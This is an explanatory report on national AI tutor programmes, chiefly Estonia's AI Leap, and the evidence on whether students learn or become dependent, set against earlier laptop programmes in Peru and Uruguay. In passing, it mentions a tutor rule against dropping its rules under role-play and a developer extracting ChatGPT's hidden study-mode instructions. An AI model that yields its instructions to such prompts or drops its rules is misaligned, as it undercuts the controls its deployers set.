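# Do AI tutors deployed at national scale produce learning or dependence?

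## What an AI tutor is, and how learning differs from dependence

An AI tutor is a product offered to students to help them learn. It is built on a large language model, an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude all run on such models. Several governments are now giving AI tutors to whole school populations, before anyone knows whether students will learn more or only produce better work while using the tool. Research on earlier classroom technology, memory and, more recently, chatbots bears on the question, but the results are hard to compare without knowing which product the students had and which of their scores the researchers recorded.

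### How one model becomes a chatbot or a tutor

When a student types a question, the software sends the model a block of text, and the model calculates and outputs what is most likely to come next. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* explains this process for lay readers. The way the model replies comes from its training. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then adjust its behaviour, stages that OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists as pre-training and post-training. Post-training favours helpful replies, and in an ordinary conversation the helpful reply to "solve this equation" is the solution. A general-purpose chatbot has no teaching restrictions and gives the answer when asked, while a guided tutor gives hints and questions before, or instead of, answers.

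The two products can share a model because the block of text holds much more than the student's question. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Its AI tutor received standing instructions, information from the student's pre-test, the conversation so far, and any current practice problem with its answer. Whoever writes that text decides much of how the model teaches.

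A trial at a large Turkish high school shows how much a chat program's instructions alone can affect the way it tutors. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues that was published in a journal in 2025, describes the trial. In autumn 2023, some classes used one chat program and some used another. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and looked the same on screen. One exercise asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. In the general-purpose version, the hidden instructions stated the exercise, asked the model to tutor the student through it, and told it to follow the student's instructions carefully. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the model typically gave an answer.

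The guided version had far longer instructions. The model had to ask for the student's own work before helping, reveal as little as possible at first, and never give the full solution, even if the student asked it to play a role or drop its rules. The instructions also included the teachers' worked solution (the slope is 2/3, so the line is 2x − 3y + 13 = 0) and a note on a likely mistake, reading the slope as 2 directly from the equation.

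Teachers can write notes like these for a few dozen exercises, but hardly for a national curriculum. The usual substitute is retrieval, in which the software searches textbooks and lecture notes for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a campus tutor that works this way. Retrieval ties the replies to the course but does not by itself stop the model from giving the answer away.

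Instructions are easy to write, but models do not always follow them. OpenAI built study mode, the guided setting in ChatGPT, out of custom instructions. In *Introducing study mode* (2025), the company accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" in exchange for being able to revise it quickly. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to print those instructions, which include a line in capitals telling the model not to do the user's work. University instructors had the same problem in the trial that Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) report in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. One rewrote the instructions several times and still found the tutor answering the discussion questions.

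The alternative is to train the teaching behaviour into the model, as Google did with LearnLM. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM in five British secondary schools, where human tutors checked every message before it was sent. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts after changing at most two characters.

The interface also affects how easily a student can leave guided tutoring. Users can switch study mode off in the middle of a conversation and get the answers, as Axios noted in *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and a staff member made sure that nobody opened another website, but students working at home have no such supervision. OpenAI has since begun automatically placing users it estimates to be under 18 in a separate version, according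 to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version can redirect a student who seems to be short-cutting an assignment to study mode, and parents or teenagers can set hours when study mode is on by default. Even so, a student with a guided tutor on a school laptop may still have an unrestricted chatbot on their phone.

### Three scores, and an invented example

Psychologists have long separated learning from performance. Soderstrom and Bjork's *Learning Versus Performance* (2015) defines learning as what people retain over the long term or can transfer to new problems, and performance as what they do during practice. It argues that performance is often an unreliable guide to learning. Performance can even be worse when people learn more, since some conditions that make practice harder and slower, which researchers call desirable difficulties, improve later memory.

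Three scores help distinguish learning from dependence on an AI tutor: students' scores with the AI, on an unassisted test (taken without the AI), and on a delayed test (an unassisted test given days, months or years after practice).

Suppose two groups of students both start at 50 points out of 100 and practise the same topic, one with an AI tutor and the other without.

| | Before practice | With the AI | Unassisted test |
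|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 50 | 80 | 55 |
| Comparison group | 50 | – | 60 |

The 80 is the score a parent or minister would see on a screen, but 25 points of that 30-point rise disappear when students work without the tool. The AI group has still learned something, because it now scores 55 alone, up from 50. But the comparison group gained 10 points in the same time, so practising with the AI left students 5 points below where they would otherwise have been. This shortfall is a learning penalty, which means that students who practised with AI score lower unassisted than comparable students who practised without it. Students can learn and still suffer a learning penalty, so knowing that they improved does not rule one out.

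A delayed test could change the conclusion. If both groups scored 54 two months later, the penalty would have disappeared. If the AI group had fallen back to 50 and the comparison group only to 58, the penalty would have grown to 8 points.

Trials have found both positive and negative effects on learning. In the Turkish school, students with the general-purpose chatbot scored 48% higher than the comparison classes on the practice problems but 17% lower on a closed-book exam afterward. The guided version had little effect on exam scores. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found learning gains. In that trial, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, some with any AI tool they liked and some with none. The AI group wrote better-rated essays, answered 7.2 percentage points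 more of the questions correctly on an unassisted test minutes later, and still led by 3.9 points after a week.

Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed 52 studies of generative AI in education in the November 2026 update of Stanford's *The Evidence Base on AI in K–12*. They concluded that the evidence does not yet show whether AI tools can produce long-term gains.

### Learning, dependence or little use

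A national rollout can end in three ways. Students may learn more than they would have without the tutor. They may become dependent on it, meaning that relying on it leaves them less able or less willing to work without it than if they had never had it. Or they may hardly use it, in which case the rollout has little effect on them.

Little use is the easiest outcome to detect, because the provider's logs record who signed in and for how long. Learning and dependence are much harder to tell apart, since most of what a ministry can readily observe looks the same under both. In both cases, students use the tutor heavily and their assisted work improves. Their unassisted scores may also rise over the year, as the invented AI group's did, simply because they are a year older and have sat in lessons. Asking the students does not help much either. Bastani and colleagues found that those who had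 used the general-purpose chatbot did worse on the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less.

Researchers can distinguish learning from dependence by testing tutored students without the AI and comparing their scores with those of similar students who did not get the tutor. Both steps are needed. An unassisted score of 55 is hard to judge without knowing that the comparison group scored 60, and a comparison group is of little use if the tutored students use the AI during the test.

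The test misses one part of dependence, the loss of willingness to work without the tutor. A student who can solve an equation alone but no longer tries to will still do well in an exam without a phone. To detect this loss, researchers have to observe what students do when they are free to choose whether to use the tutor.

### The measures and study designs

Tests have different scales, so researchers convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores spread around the average. A gain of 0.1 SD moves a middle student from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. If the SD in the invented example were 20 points, the 5-point penalty would be 0.25 SD, which would move a middle student down to about the 40th percentile. Contractor and Reyes measured a lead of 7.2 points, or 0.28 SD, and a lead of 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD, a week later. The lead shrank by almost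 half in points but only a quarter in SD because scores on the later test were less spread out. For comparison, Li and colleagues cite a median gain of 0.10 SD across randomized studies of programmes in schools.

A randomized trial assigns the AI tutor by lottery, so the groups differ only by chance at the start. Without a lottery, keen students or well-run schools tend to get the tutor first, and their later scores partly reflect those advantages. The lottery can assign individual students, whole classes or whole schools. Assigning individual students gives the most precise estimate for a given number of children, but classmates share logins and answers, and a teacher with half a class using the tutor will probably teach the other half differently too. Assigning whole classes or schools keeps the groups separate.

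Randomizing by class makes the estimate less precise. Students in one class share a teacher and a timetable, so thirty of them provide much less information than thirty students scattered across a country. The university trial had 7,200 students, but it randomly assigned whole classes to start using AI either immediately or a term later. The analysis of exam scores relied on 44 class-terms (one class taught for one term) from the experiment, plus records from earlier years. Li and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.32 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59, which ranges from a barely worthwhile gain to a very large one.

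Some students offered a tool by lottery will not use it. Take-up is the share of students offered the tool who use it, and how much they use it. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone offered the tool, whether or not they used it. Bastani and colleagues report this effect. In five class sessions the assigned program did not run as planned, in some cases because laptops arrived late, but they still counted those students in their assigned groups. Dropping non-users, or comparing users with non-users, would make the groups no longer random, because students who choose to log in are rarely typical.

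Where the offer does nothing for those who ignore it, and the comparison group cannot get the tool, simple arithmetic links the quantities:

effect of assignment = share who use the tool × average effect on those users

About 70% of the students whom Contractor and Reyes allowed to use AI did so, while almost none of the comparison group did. On those assumptions, the 0.28 SD effect of being allowed to use AI implies an effect of about 0.40 SD for the students who used it. By the same calculation, a tutor that adds 0.3 SD for its users raises the national average by 0.03 SD if 10% of students use it, which is too little for most trials to detect. An effect of assignment near zero can therefore mean that the tutor doesn't help or that few students used it, and take-up figures are needed to tell which. The assumption that the comparison group doesn't use AI is also fragile now that any student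 with a phone can reach a chatbot. If both groups use one at home, a trial measures what the official tutor adds to that use.

Governments often introduce a tutor without using a lottery to decide who gets it. Researchers can then use a quasi-experiment, which compares groups separated by a rule or accident of the rollout. If a ministry sends the tutor first to schools with more than 500 pupils, schools with 510 and 490 are probably much alike, so a gap in their later scores is some evidence of the tutor's effect. If a delivery delay leaves one province a year behind, that province can serve as the comparison group, provided its scores had followed the same trend as the others' beforehand. Such studies can be persuasive, but each depends on an argument that nothing else differed between the groups, and the reader has to judge that argument.

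### Older models in the trials

Current models solve almost all school exercises, so a student can hand over nearly any homework task and expect a correct result. This is an extreme case of what psychologists call cognitive offloading. Students could not expect such reliable answers when researchers ran most of the published trials. The tools named in Walker and colleagues' tables are mostly GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released between 2022 and 2024; two of the 52 studies used GPT-5. When Bastani and colleagues gave the general-purpose chatbot each of their 57 practice problems ten times, it answered correctly 51% of the time.

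Newer models are more accurate, which changes how to read the older results. When a chatbot was wrong half the time, copying from it earned poor marks, so students had some reason to check its work. They now have much less reason to check, but guided tutors have also improved, because they are less likely to explain a wrong method or mark a right answer wrong. The older trials are still good evidence of how students behave when they can get an answer by sending one message, but their effect sizes are a weaker guide to the effects of a tutor running on a 2026 model.

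## National AI tutor programmes and what they have measured

Estonia's AI Leap (TI-Hüpe) is the best-documented attempt to give a whole country's students the same AI tutor. By mid-2026 it had published a good deal about how many people used the tutor and what they thought of it, but nothing yet about what they had learned. El Salvador, South Korea and Peru have their own programmes, which differ widely in what they give students and how many they reach.

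### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's programme takes its name from Tiger Leap, which put computers and internet access into the country's schools in the 1990s. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), a notice from the European Commission's platform on national education policies, set out the plan in March 2025. From 1 September, about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers would get AI learning applications, and another 38,000 students would follow in 2026. The state and private donors each pay half. A case study from Apolitical, a network for public servants, puts the pilot year's budget at €4 million, or about €200 per student, including teachers' accounts and training.

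Teachers received free premium accounts for ChatGPT and Gemini on time, in August 2025, and schools set up groups in which teachers work out together how to use AI in their subjects. Students had to wait because Estonian law gave schools no basis for using AI applications in formal teaching. ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported this problem before the launch, and also reported that the developers had found students didn't want the app. An amendment in December 2025 resolved the legal problem, and the app opened to students nationally in late January 2026. Apart from about 900 who tested it in the autumn, students had roughly four months with the app before the summer, although official descriptions date the programme from September 2025.

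The app, Iti, is a guided tutor that runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for schools and universities. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI on Iti's behaviour. If a student requests an essay about Greek gods, Iti first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is pressed for time, whereas ordinary ChatGPT writes the essay. Iti keeps its replies short and writes only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

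Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for how Iti should behave, and the team continuously tests the app against them and adjusts it where it falls short. The criteria include helping students plan, prompting them to find their own mistakes, asking them to explain their reasoning and suggesting ways to practise in a new setting. These checks are sensible because instructions to a model easily fail in practice, but they measure the tutor's behaviour rather than students' learning. A student who stops after two questions could learn nothing even from an app that meets all 19 criteria.

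Teachers can't easily see which of these happens. Ivo Visak, who heads the AI Leap Foundation, said in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that a new law treats students' chats as private correspondence, which teachers may read only with the student's explicit consent. He compared chat data to genetic data, which is also highly protected. As a result, a teacher who receives a good piece of homework has no routine way of knowing how much of the thinking behind it the student did in response to Iti's questions.

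### How many students and teachers use it

Of the 156 eligible schools, 154 joined, but individual take-up was much lower. *TI-hüpe programm 2025/26* (Visak, 2026) gives these counts for May 2026, four months after students got access. The percentages here are shares of everyone invited.

| May 2026 | Students (Iti) | Teachers (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Invited to open an account | 19,674 | 5,174 |
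| Opened one | 12,417 (63%) | 3,895 (75%) |
| Used it that month | 5,705 (29%) | 2,113 (41%) |

AI Leap aimed for 80% of invited students to open an account and 60% of account holders to use it each month. Meeting both targets would have meant monthly use by 48% of invited students, but the actual figure was 29%. Monthly use is also a generous measure, since a student who logged in once in May counts the same as one who worked with Iti every evening.

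In March, according to Apolitical, 7,700 students had activated accounts and just under half of them used the app each week. By May there were 4,700 more accounts, but only 46% of account holders used the app at least once a month. Anyone who uses the app weekly also uses it monthly, so the share of active account holders probably fell, and at best held steady, as the number of accounts grew. The keenest students may have signed up first, or the novelty may have worn off.

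Activation of teachers' accounts rose more steadily, from 59% in December 2025 to 71% in March 2026. Apolitical reports that weekly users rose from 1,456 to 3,523 over the same months. The March figure is higher than the 2,113 monthly users in Visak's table, probably because Apolitical's count includes Gemini.

Activation of an official account is a poor guide to how much AI people use. Over 90% of the teachers who answered AI Leap's spring survey had used AI at work, more than twice the share of invited teachers who used the official ChatGPT account in May. The same gap very likely exists among students, so those who don't use Iti may still be using other AI tools. Piret Oppi, the programme's manager, wrote in *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, that a study in early 2024 had already found 90% of upper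 secondary students using AI for learning.

The students' comments help explain why so many stayed away. AI Leap surveyed 182 of them in spring 2026, and they rated their overall satisfaction at 3.07 against a target of 4.2. Only 20% were enthusiastic about recommending the app and almost half were critics, which gave it a score of −27.5 (the share of enthusiasts minus the share of critics). Some liked that Iti doesn't hand over the answer and compared it to an assistant teacher. The main complaints were that it asks too many questions, that its default to Estonian causes confusion in foreign-language work, and that ordinary ChatGPT is better. With so few respondents, the exact scores mean little, but the complaints are what one would expect when a guided tutor competes with a free chatbot that answers at once.

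Helis Luks, an intern at AI Leap, interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers in five schools between February and April, and described the results in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026). The gap between schools surprised her most. In some, people didn't know how to create an account or change a password, while in others the school's leaders had taken up AI early. Luks attributes the uneven use of Iti mainly to differences in how much students had heard about it and how interested they were. Students praised its explanations, but some found its guiding questions too easy. Its tendency to withhold answers made some students think and annoyed others.

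Between late 2025 and spring 2026, the share of teachers who told AI Leap they had changed homework because of AI rose from 66% to 71%, and the share who had changed how they assess students rose from 29% to 31%. The first survey had 1,117 respondents and the second 880, so these small rises could come from a change in who replied. If the figures are roughly right, most Estonian teachers have changed the homework they set, but only about a third have changed how they assess students. That matters for dependence because students graded on finished work have good reason to prefer a chatbot that produces it. The seven upper secondary maths teachers Kivi interviewed for a master's thesis said that students widely used AI in maths, often to get the solution quickly.

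### The Estonian trial

In October 2025, Visak (2025) listed AI Leap's intended effects: better subject knowledge, better study skills such as self-management, more AI literacy and fewer dropouts. He said usage data and user feedback would cover the short term, and pointed to impact studies by universities for the long term.

The main study is a randomized trial run by the University of Tartu with Stanford University and OpenAI. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes two groups of measurements. The first comes from students' chats, with names removed. Software picks out "learning moments" and scores whether the student reached the goal and whether the tutor followed good teaching practice. It then tracks the same student over several months for signs of persistence, planning and self-directed study. The second group consists of established tests of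 abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory, which students take through ChatGPT before, during and after their period of access. Researchers can add exam scores where a school system supplies them.

Only the second group can reveal dependence. Chat logs exist only for students who chat, and they record how a student works with the tutor present. A student who persists through ten of Iti's questions may not persist through a page of algebra alone. Exam scores would be the most useful addition. Estonian students take state exams at the end of grade 12, so those who were in grade 11 during the pilot year will take them in spring 2027, about a year after they first had the app.

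Those scores will be informative only if the trial has a suitable comparison group, and it is hard to see where one would come from, because AI Leap chose to cover every upper secondary school from the outset so that all students had the same access. Neither OpenAI nor Apolitical explains what the lottery assigns. It could decide when students get access, which version of the app they get, or what training their school receives. A lottery between two versions of Iti would show which version teaches better, but not whether students learn more with Iti than without it.

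The size of the trial is also unclear. In March 2026 OpenAI gave a figure of nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18, while Visak's later slides give more than 9,000. The larger figure matches the number of students invited to use the app, so it may describe access and the smaller one participation. The size matters because take-up is low. If Iti raised scores by 0.3 SD among the 29% who use it monthly and did nothing for the rest, the average effect of assignment would be about 0.09 SD. A trial that assigned 9,000 students individually could detect an effect that small, but one that assigned 154 whole schools might well miss it.

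OpenAI's role in the trial calls for some caution, because the company supplies the product and helped build the instruments that will be used to evaluate it. OpenAI has so far been reasonably candid about its results. In the same article, it reports a trial of study mode with over 300 college students. It assigned them to one of two versions of study mode or to ordinary web search without AI summaries. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher than the comparison group on a microeconomics exam. OpenAI also reported that the difference on a neuroscience exam was too small to distinguish from chance. The sessions were nominally 40 minutes long, and OpenAI itself concluded that what matters is whether such gains last.

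AI Leap is expanding before its full impact study is complete. In 2026/27 it is adding vocational schools and the new grade 10, with 38,000 students by Visak's figures, and offering tools and training to as many as 15,000 teachers in basic schools, which run up to grade 9. Euronews (2026) gives a total of 48,000 students over two years, about 10,000 fewer than the sum of the two cohorts. Basic-school pupils do not get Iti for now, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), though Visak acknowledged there that they already use AI on a massive scale. According to his slides, interim results from the trial are due in the 2026/27 school year and the full impact study in 2027/28.

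According to the slides, the app will also become "more flexible" this year, presumably in response to the complaint about too many questions. A tutor that requires less effort will probably attract more students, but that effort may be what made it useful. The change also means that the first results will be for a version of Iti that students no longer have.

Until then, people are likely to rely on Estonia's international test scores, which can't show whether Iti helps students learn. In PISA 2025, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, Estonia came first in Europe in science and maths and second to Ireland in reading, with 508 points in maths and 499 in reading, according to Õpetajate Leht's *PISA 2025* (2026). The test took place before Iti's national launch. A future round would also reveal little about Iti unless the programme is extended to younger pupils, because most Estonian 15-year-olds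 are still in basic school, where pupils still don't have the app. And a national average has no comparison group, so anything from the curriculum to students' phones could cause a later rise or fall. The scores are useful as a baseline. They describe a school system that was already among the strongest in the world, with science results steady since 2022, and a tutor that works there may work less well where teachers have less support.

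### El Salvador, South Korea and Peru

In December 2025 El Salvador and xAI, the American company that makes the Grok models, announced that Grok would reach more than one million students in over 5,000 public schools within two years. That is about fifty times the size of Estonia's pilot. If Salvadoran students took to Grok at the rate Estonians took to Iti, only about 290,000 of a million would use it in a given month. A chatbot that simply answers questions might be used more, but more use would not necessarily be good. Students in the Turkish trial readily used a chatbot that gave them answers, and then did worse in the exam.

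The Salvadoran government has called the results of its Grok pilot promising. Judging that claim requires knowing who collected the data, whether students took the tests without Grok, and whether anyone tested similar students who never had it.

South Korea's education ministry introduced AI textbooks in March 2025 for maths, English and computer science in selected grades. They were closer to practice software than to a chatbot, mainly diagnosing each student's level and choosing exercises to match. The ministry had planned to make them compulsory, but after protests from parents and teachers it let schools decide whether to use them in the first year. In August 2025 the National Assembly reclassified them from official textbooks to supplementary material. The rollout had failed politically after barely one term, before anyone could learn much about the textbooks' effect on students.

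The World Bank has started smaller in Peru, which had already tried a national rollout of school laptops. The bank's AI maths tutor and career coach cover 85 schools and about 4,500 students, less than a quarter of the number in Estonia's pilot. Most Peruvian schools don't have the tutor, so researchers can still find comparable students without it, which is no longer easy in Estonia's upper secondary schools. The career coach needs a separate measure, because students can make better plans for work or college without improving at maths.

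### The case for and against a national rollout

Suppliers usually begin with the scarcity of human tutors. Few families can pay for one, and OpenAI argues that a tool like ChatGPT can offer personal support to any student at any time. *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's announcement of AI Leap, quoted Neerav Kingsland, then head of business development at Anthropic, who predicted that other countries would probably follow the Estonian model. Anthropic was in talks to join the programme at the time, though it had no part in developing the app. Human tutors are scarce, but the suppliers' argument depends on students using an AI tutor as they would a human one, and Estonia's data provide little evidence that they do.

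Governments have a stronger argument, which is that students already use AI. Visak told GovInsider that banning AI is not an option when it is so easy to reach, and that if the state does not steer its use, private companies will. On this view, the choice is between a guided tutor and a general-purpose chatbot on the student's phone. Unguided use may also widen the gaps between students, because those with good study habits can use a chatbot to get ahead while others rely on it instead of thinking for themselves. AI Leap's backers know of the experiments in which students did worse once they lost access to the AI. Saadjärv, speaking for the programme in The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, answered that Estonia wants "self-directed learners" who understand that relying entirely on ChatGPT teaches them nothing.

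This argument works only if the guided tutor replaces some of the chatbot use. If students turn to Iti for questions they would otherwise have worked out alone, and still go to ChatGPT when an essay is due, the state has added AI to their studies without removing any of the harm. Monthly user counts can't show whether this is happening. AI Leap would need to know how much students use other chatbots, and whether those with Iti use them less. The complaint that ordinary ChatGPT is better suggests that at least some students tried both and went back.

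TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment* lists 12 risks identified in a review that AI Leap commissioned from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. They include less reliable grades, a weaker relationship between teacher and student, and a price rise by the supplier that the state budget would struggle to absorb. The reviewers still concluded that AI could strengthen Estonian education considerably, provided that educational goals guide the technology. They worked from 22 January to 30 June 2026, almost exactly the period in which students first used the app, so their advice could shape the second year but not the launch. Visak has also described the programme as being developed while already in use.

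It is also doubtful that other countries could do the same. In Education Technology Society's podcast episode *Is Estonia leading the world with school AI?*, Emanuele Bardone of the University of Tartu discussed how Estonia's government was able to take this approach and why others may find it hard to copy. Estonia has about 20,000 students in the two grades it began with, a university team to adjust the tutor and two trained lead teachers in each school. A ministry with a million students and few specialists would get a tutor much closer to the supplier's standard product.

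Some school systems, including New York City and Los Angeles, instead restricted AI in 2026. As Visak's objection implies, schools cannot control what students do on their phones at home, but they can protect lessons and tests in which students have to work unaided. Restricting AI also keeps schools from endorsing a tool whose effects nobody has measured. A country could combine the two policies by offering a guided tutor for homework and keeping AI out of most lessons. Estonian students at AI Leap's discussion events asked for something in between. According to Jezierski, in *Students expect clear rules for using AI*, they wanted above all to agree clear rules on AI with their teachers.

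## Laptop programmes in Peru, Uruguay and Maine

Governments have given schoolchildren new technology on this scale before. Between 2006 and 2012, 20 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean gave nearly 10 million laptops to public school students, according to *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024). Some of those children have since reached university age, so researchers can study the long-term effects, which nobody can yet do for AI tutors. The best evidence comes from Peru, where a lottery decided which of several hundred rural schools received laptops. Uruguay gave them to every child in public primary school, region by region, and the US state of Maine gave them to every public school student in two grades.

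### The theory of One Laptop per Child

One Laptop per Child (OLPC) began at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its leader, Nicholas Negroponte, drew on the ideas of his colleague Seymour Papert. Papert was a mathematician who had worked with the child psychologist Jean Piaget and helped create Logo, a programming language for children. He thought that children learn best while making something they care about, such as a drawing, a game or a piece of music. A child who writes a Logo program to draw a square has to work out that the pointer must turn 90 degrees at each corner. If the child types 80, the last line doesn't meet the first, so the child can see the mistake without a teacher marking it.

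Negroponte and Papert wanted each child to own a laptop so that they could explore at home whenever they were curious, instead of waiting for a turn in a school computer room. *Why online science education falls short* describes the core assumption as a belief that access to devices would unlock creativity, increase motivation and improve learning.

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) lists OLPC's five principles: children own the laptops, they are aged 6 to 12, every child and teacher gets one, the laptops connect to each other or to the internet, and the software is free and open source. None of these concerns lessons, and Cristia and colleagues found little on OLPC's website about how to fit the laptops into ordinary teaching or what teachers should do with them.

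The XO was a small, sturdy laptop that used little power. OLPC announced it in 2005 at a price of $100, but governments paid about $200. Peru and Uruguay became its two largest customers.

### Peru

Peru started its programme in 2008 and distributed about 902,000 laptops. At $200 each, they cost about $180 million before training and repairs. Peru was spending about $438 a year on each primary pupil at the time, so a laptop cost nearly half as much as a year of schooling.

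The education ministry chose 39 programs for the XO, including a word processor, a calculator, a drawing program, puzzles such as Sudoku, music software, three programming environments and sections of Wikipedia. The ministry also loaded about 200 children's books, a large library in villages where only about a quarter of families without the programme had more than five books at home. Hardly any of the rural schools studied had internet access, and the XO did not run Windows, so children could not easily install other games.

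Cristia and colleagues ran the first large randomized trial of the programme, in small primary schools in poor rural districts. A lottery gave laptops to two-thirds of the schools. The final sample had 209 schools with laptops and 110 without. The researchers tested pupils after about 15 months.

The laptops reached the children. Schools in the programme had 1.18 computers per student, against 0.12 in the comparison schools. In the previous week, 82% of pupils in the programme had used a computer at school and 42% had used one at home, against 26% and 4%. In the laptops' usage records, which are more reliable than children's memories, almost half the pupils had started four or more sessions in the previous week and 15% had started none. An average session lasted about 40 minutes.

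The programme nevertheless had no detectable effect on maths or language. The average effect of assignment was 0.003 SD (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.11). An effect of 0.10 SD, which is typical of school programmes, would lie at the very edge of that range. Sixth-graders gained 0.21 SD in maths, but Cristia and colleagues tested several subgroups, which makes it more likely that one would show a gain by chance.

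Pupils with laptops did somewhat better on three tests of general mental skill. In the first, they chose the figure that completes a pattern. In the second, they wrote as many words beginning with P as they could in three minutes, and in the third, they matched symbols to numbers at speed. The average gain was 0.11 SD, about what a child normally gains in five months, though the confidence interval just included zero. In 40% of the schools, testers gave pupils too long on the timed tests. When Cristia and colleagues left those schools out, the gain rose to 0.20 SD. *Technology and child development*, the later journal version by Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, presents these gains more cautiously than the 2012 paper.

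Supporters of OLPC could reasonably object that this was a poor test of the theory, because only about 40% of pupils had used the laptop at home in the week before the survey. Many schools kept the machines locked up, and some parents feared having to pay for a broken one. *One laptop per child at home* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2015) tested home use directly. The researchers gave about 1,000 XO laptops by lottery to primary school children in Lima. Children who won a laptop scored about 0.8 SD higher on a test of how to use it, a very large gain, but no higher on school achievement or cognitive skills. Their teachers also reported that they put less effort into schoolwork. Teachers may have known who had won a laptop, which could have biased their ratings, but the finding suggests that new technology can reduce effort even when test scores don't change.

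Another objection is that 15 months is too short. Teachers need time to learn what a new tool is good for, and habits that children form at eight may benefit them at sixteen. Cueto and colleagues tested this in 531 other rural schools from the same lottery, 296 with laptops and 235 without. They used national exams and enrolment records up to 2019 to follow individual children from primary school towards university.

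The table gives the main test results from the two rural studies. It omits fourth grade, where Cueto and colleagues had scores for only two age groups and estimated an effect on reading of −0.13 SD (−0.28 to 0.01).

| Test | Effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, after 15 months | 0.05 | −0.07 to 0.17 |
| Language, after 15 months | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.07 |
| Cognitive skills, after 15 months | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
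| Second-grade maths, 2009–2016 | −0.04 | −0.14 to 0.05 |
| Second-grade reading, 2009–2016 | −0.06 | −0.15 to 0.04 |
| Eighth-grade maths | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.11 |
| Eighth-grade reading | −0.01 | −0.11 to 0.09 |

Second-grade exam results did not trend upward the longer schools had the laptops. Each year's second-graders had spent at most two years with the machines, so an upward trend would have suggested that schools were getting better at using them. Children who had laptops in primary school also did no better on the eighth-grade exams.

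Progress through school may have slowed slightly. In an average year, 86.9% of pupils in the comparison schools moved up a grade, and the programme lowered that share by 1.0 percentage point, with a confidence interval from about −2.0 to just below zero. In the 2024 paper, Cueto and colleagues also estimated that the share of children finishing primary school on time fell by 2.2 points (−4.4 to 0.0) and the share finishing secondary school on time fell by 3.1 points (−6.2 to 0.0). After adjusting for the number of outcomes examined, they could not rule out chance for either estimate. Almost all the children in both groups eventually finished primary school.

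Later versions make weaker claims about these delays. In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) report no significant effects on finishing primary or secondary school. The only delay they still report is slower progress between grades. In their summary for the Cato Institute, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), they say the estimates for finishing on time are too imprecise to rule out no effect. A small delay is possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

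The gap in laptop access between the two groups of schools also narrowed over time. The government began giving some laptops to the comparison schools in 2011, and by 2019 these schools had about 0.4 per student. From 2014, the number in the original laptop schools fell as machines broke or went missing. This probably does not explain the lack of gains, because the results were the same for the older children, who attended school when the gap was greatest.

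### Uruguay

Uruguay's Plan Ceibal was the first OLPC programme to cover a whole country. It started in one province in late 2007, and by October 2009 every pupil and teacher in public primary schools had a laptop. By October 2013 it had distributed a million machines, at about $180 each, to some 625,000 students. Many of them had exchanged their XO for a more powerful laptop in secondary school. The software was much like Peru's, but Ceibal also installed wireless internet in schools and public squares, and children took their laptops home, so Uruguay followed OLPC's principles more closely than Peru did.

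The order of Uruguay's rollout made a comparison possible, even though the government did not use a lottery to decide who got a laptop first. It started in the provinces and left Montevideo until 2009, to break with the habit of favouring the capital. It did not choose schools by their results. By October 2009, some sixth-graders had had a laptop for almost two years and others for less than a month, for reasons that had little to do with how well they were doing at school.

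In *El impacto en el aprendizaje del programa Una Laptop por Niño*, De Melo, Machado and Miranda (2017) used this difference to study the laptops' effect on maths and reading. They had scores for about 2,000 children in 90 schools who took tests in third grade, before the programme, and again three years later. Ceibal's records gave the exact day each child received a laptop. If laptops helped, children who had owned one for longer should have improved more between the two tests.

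This reasoning works only if both groups would have improved at the same rate without laptops. An English working-paper version, *The Impact of a One Laptop per Child Program on Learning*, shows how much the result depends on that assumption. The simplest calculation gave a gain in maths of 0.16 SD for each year with a laptop. But Montevideo and the provinces were already changing differently. By 2007 the share of inexperienced teachers in the capital had fallen by about 5 percentage points relative to the rest of the country. When de Melo and colleagues allowed Montevideo to follow its own trend, the estimated gain in maths shrank to 0.04 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.23. The estimate for reading was −0.07 SD (−0.28 to 0.15).

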